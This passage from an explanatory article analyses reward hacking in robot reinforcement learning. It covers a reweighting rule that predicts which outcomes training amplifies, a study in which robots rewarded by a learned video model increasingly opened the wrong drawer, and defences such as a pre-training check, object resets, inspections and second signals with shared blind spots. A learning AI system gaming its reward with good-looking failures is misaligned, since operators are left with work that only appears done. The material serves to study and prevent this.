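A simple rule predicts which outcomes become more common. Many training methods raise the average reward while penalizing large departures from the robot's initial behaviour. If pᵢ is the share of attempts that end in outcome i, p₀ᵢ is its initial share and rᵢ is its reward, the learner solves

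maximize Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / p₀ᵢ)

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the new shares are from the old ones. β sets the size of the penalty, so a small β means strong optimization. Because the shares must add up to 1, the derivative with respect to each pᵢ has to equal the same constant, λ:

rᵢ − β ln(pᵢ / p₀ᵢ) − β = λ

Solving for pᵢ gives the reweighting rule:

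p(outcome) ∝ p₀(outcome) · exp(reward / β)

Suppose 20% of a robot's attempts succeed, 15% are failures that look good, and 65% are other failures. Their rewards are 0.64, 0.61 and 0.20, and β is 0.2. The rule multiplies the initial shares by 24.5, 21.1 and 2.7, which gives 4.91, 3.17 and 1.77. Dividing each by their sum gives new shares of about 50%, 32% and 18%.

Successes and good-looking failures have both more than doubled, although the reward ranks successes higher. Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common whenever its reward is above the average for all attempts, which is 0.35 here. Most attempts are obvious failures with low rewards, so the reward for a good-looking failure is easily above average.

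The next table shows what happens as optimization gets stronger. The last two columns repeat the calculation with a reward of 0.70 for good-looking failures, slightly above the reward for success.

| β | Success (failure earns 0.61) | Good-looking failure (earns 0.61) | Success (failure earns 0.70) | Good-looking failure (earns 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
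| 1 | 26% | 19% | 26% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 32% | 42% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 35% | 42% | 57% |
| 0.05 | 71% | 29% | 29% | 71% |
| 0.02 | 86% | 14% | 6% | 94% |

If the reward ranks successes above good-looking failures, strong optimization eventually removes most of those failures. If it ranks the failures higher, the success rate doubles and then collapses as optimization gets stronger. The success rate at a β of 0.2 looks good in both cases, so checking it only there would not warn an engineer of the collapse.

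### Opening the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on robots trained with learned reward models. Its main reward model, Robometer, uses eight video frames and a written instruction to estimate the probability that the robot succeeded. The instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The upper drawer was already slightly open, and an attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer further out and failed to open the middle one.

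The robot's initial program came from demonstrations. In simulation, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers trained it further with different rewards, including the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened. Another reward model, RoboReward, grades each video from 1 to 5.

| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
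|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer passed the two checks engineers usually make on a reward model. Task success rose during training, and when given a random success and a random failure from the initial program, the model scored the success higher 85% of the time. But most of those failures were attempts that opened nothing. When the failure involved the wrong object, the model scored the success higher only 54% of the time, little better than chance.

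Robometer gave successes a mean score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the mean for all attempts was 0.32. These scores are close to those in the worked example. The rule predicted Robometer's result fairly well. It predicted rises of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, and the actual rises over eight training runs were 10.0 and 10.2. For another reward, it greatly overestimated the gain in success, predicting 33 points when the robot achieved 16. The rule can only reweight behaviour the robot already shows, whereas training also creates new behaviour and may stop short of the optimum.

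The effect carried over to a real robot arm, which ran the programs trained in simulation without further training. Each row covers 120 trials.

| Program | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the true completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14-point gap between the two trained programs has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 25 points, so we can be fairly confident of its direction but not of its size.

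In a more restricted simulation, the learner could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steered the robot. These tests started from a different program, whose wrong-object failures Robometer scored higher than its successes. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4, similar to the results in the bottom right of the table of β values.

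Luo and colleagues tested reward models that stand in for human raters. A person watching the video would probably notice that the robot had opened the wrong drawer, so the study is weak evidence about how often people make this mistake. But the reweighting rule applies to any reward, whoever supplies it. To the people who judged the simulated hand, hovering in front of the object looked like success.

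A machine learning from live ratings also has fewer chances to find a trick that raises its score. Each of these training runs used 5,040 attempts, far more than a person would want to judge, whereas the operators in the sealing and food studies judged a few dozen. A person who notices a trick can change their standard, which a frozen reward model can't do.

### A check before training, and a repair

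Because the rule needs only the initial program's attempts, engineers can apply it before they train anything. Luo and colleagues' check has four steps:

1. Run the initial program on a set of test scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. A simulator can do this, or a person can watch the videos.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher, on average, than the attempts they could replace.

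In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt, so the check compares its score with the mean score of all the others. In a second task, stacking a red cube on a block beside a decoy cube, the initial program picked a cube by its position. Stacking the decoy therefore mostly replaced stacking the red cube, so the check compares the scores for those two outcomes. In one arrangement, Robometer scored wrong stacks at 0.67 and right ones at 0.55, and the check predicted that training would increase wrong stacks. They rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, the check predicted no increase, and wrong stacks disappeared after training.

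The check was right in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts. But someone has to think of the failure in advance to label it, and the check can't reveal a trick that the initial program never performs.

The repair removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, the software puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, renders the video frames again, and has Robometer score the new frames. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer now looks as if nothing happened. Training with this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training with the true completion signal. On the real arm, the success rate was 18.3% and the wrong-object failure rate was 10.8%.

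Rendering the frames again without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset. A cruder rule, giving no reward if any unnamed object moved, failed on the drawers because successful attempts also nudged other drawers. The reset requires a simulator that can move objects back, but the trained program can then run on a real robot. The reset wouldn't have helped with the false grasp, because the hand didn't move anything it shouldn't have.

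### What each defence can catch

Adding a side camera can expose a false grasp by showing the gap between the hand and the object. But an extra view helps only if it shows something the existing views miss. Robometer's frames already showed which drawer had opened, yet when the researchers changed the instruction to name the top drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. Extra cameras probably wouldn't have corrected this error.

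Held-out inspection means checking some attempts with a signal that the learner never receives as reward. Hong and colleagues used hidden inspectors to do this with factory workers. It can reveal any gaming that the inspection covers, but it has to check enough attempts. If 24% of attempts are failures that look good, inspecting 10 random attempts has a 94% chance of finding at least one. If only 2% are, the chance is 18%, and reaching 95% takes about 150 inspections.

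The inspection results also have to stay out of the reward. If engineers train 50 versions of a robot and keep the one with the best inspection results, they have started optimizing for the inspection too. They then need a new check to find out how good the chosen version is.

Destructive tests can find faults that aren't visible on the surface, such as bubbles in sealant or holes in metal. A factory can't cut open every part, but it can cut a random sample and include the results in the reward. If the good-looking failures in the worked example are hollow beads, the factory could cut one bead in ten and subtract a penalty whenever it finds a hollow one. The penalty would have to be at least 3.1, about five times the reward for a good bead, to bring the average reward for hollow beads below that of the average attempt.

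Such rare, large penalties are hard to learn from. For a hollow bead, the penalty alone would give the reward a standard deviation of 0.93, more than the gap between a success and an obvious failure, so the robot would need many beads before the average became clear. The factory also has to choose which beads to cut at random, so that the robot can't predict them. If it always cuts the last bead of a shift, the robot could learn to make only that one solid.

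Limits on optimization, such as a larger β or an earlier stop, help only with some kinds of gaming. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the early gains were real and the harm came later, so stopping in time would have kept the benefit. The drawer robot had no such moment. In the tests that started from the other program, the two outcomes rose together from the first checkpoint:

| Training iterations | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
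|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Stopping at 10 iterations would have prevented most of the harm but also lost most of the benefit. Luo and colleagues conclude that once a reward fails the check, the reward itself has to change.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the reward regularly. In their model, a person periodically reviews the current state and rewards the qualities that currently matter most. If the machine wastes nothing and changes things slowly compared with the person's reviews, each round is an improvement, until the qualities in the reward matter no more than the ones left out. For the sealing robot, the person would reward even width until the beads are uniform and then reward fewer bubbles, which still requires knowing that bubbles matter.

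### When two signals fail together

A second signal is the most general defence, provided it has different blind spots. Luo and colleagues used 384 attempts labelled by the simulator to train a small program, which they call a verifier, to estimate from the robot's cameras whether the task had succeeded. They multiplied Robometer's score by the verifier's, so the reward was low unless both were high. From the other starting program, this raised success by 15.5 points, compared with 8.4 for Robometer alone, and wrong-object failures no longer rose. But the verifier did just as well by itself, with a gain of 15.8 points, so the benefit came from the verifier, and Robometer added nothing that the researchers could detect.

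RoboReward would have been a poor choice of second signal. It gave successes and wrong-object failures the same mean score, 0.95, so averaging or multiplying its scores with Robometer's would not have fixed the blind spot.

The reweighting rule shows why shared blind spots matter so much. Suppose 20% of the sealing robot's beads are sound before training. The table divides the faulty beads by which signal detects the fault. It shows the mix after training with a β of 0.2 and a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing.

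| Bead | Before training | Reward for passing the scanner | Reward for passing both scanner and inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20% | 50% | 82% |
| Faulty, and neither detects it | 4% | 10% | 16% |
| Faulty, and only the inspectors detect it | 16% | 40% | 0.4% |
| Faulty, and only the scanner detects it | 16% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Faulty, and both detect it | 44% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

Requiring both signals removes nearly every fault that either one can detect. But the share of beads with faults that neither detects rises from 4% to 16%. Stronger optimization wouldn't reduce this share, because these beads earn exactly the same reward as sound ones. Under this rule, there will always be one such bead for every five sound ones, and a real learner might find new ways to make them.

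Two signals are likely to fail together if they draw on the same information. A rater and a reward model that watch the same video both miss whatever it doesn't show. Signals also share information when a camera system copies inspectors' grades, or when inspectors see a scanner's readings before they rate. A laser and a human eye work differently, but both detect only the surface of the sealant, so either would be better paired with a test that presses water against the finished seal.

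A factory can test for a shared blind spot by cutting open a batch of beads and checking how the scanner and the inspectors had judged the faulty ones. In the table, the scanner and the inspectors each pass 20 of every 80 faulty beads, and 4 pass both, close to the 5 or so expected if their misses were independent. If 15 passed both instead, sound beads would make up only 57% of the beads that pass both tests, compared with 50% of all beads that pass the scanner, and the factory would be paying inspectors for very little protection.
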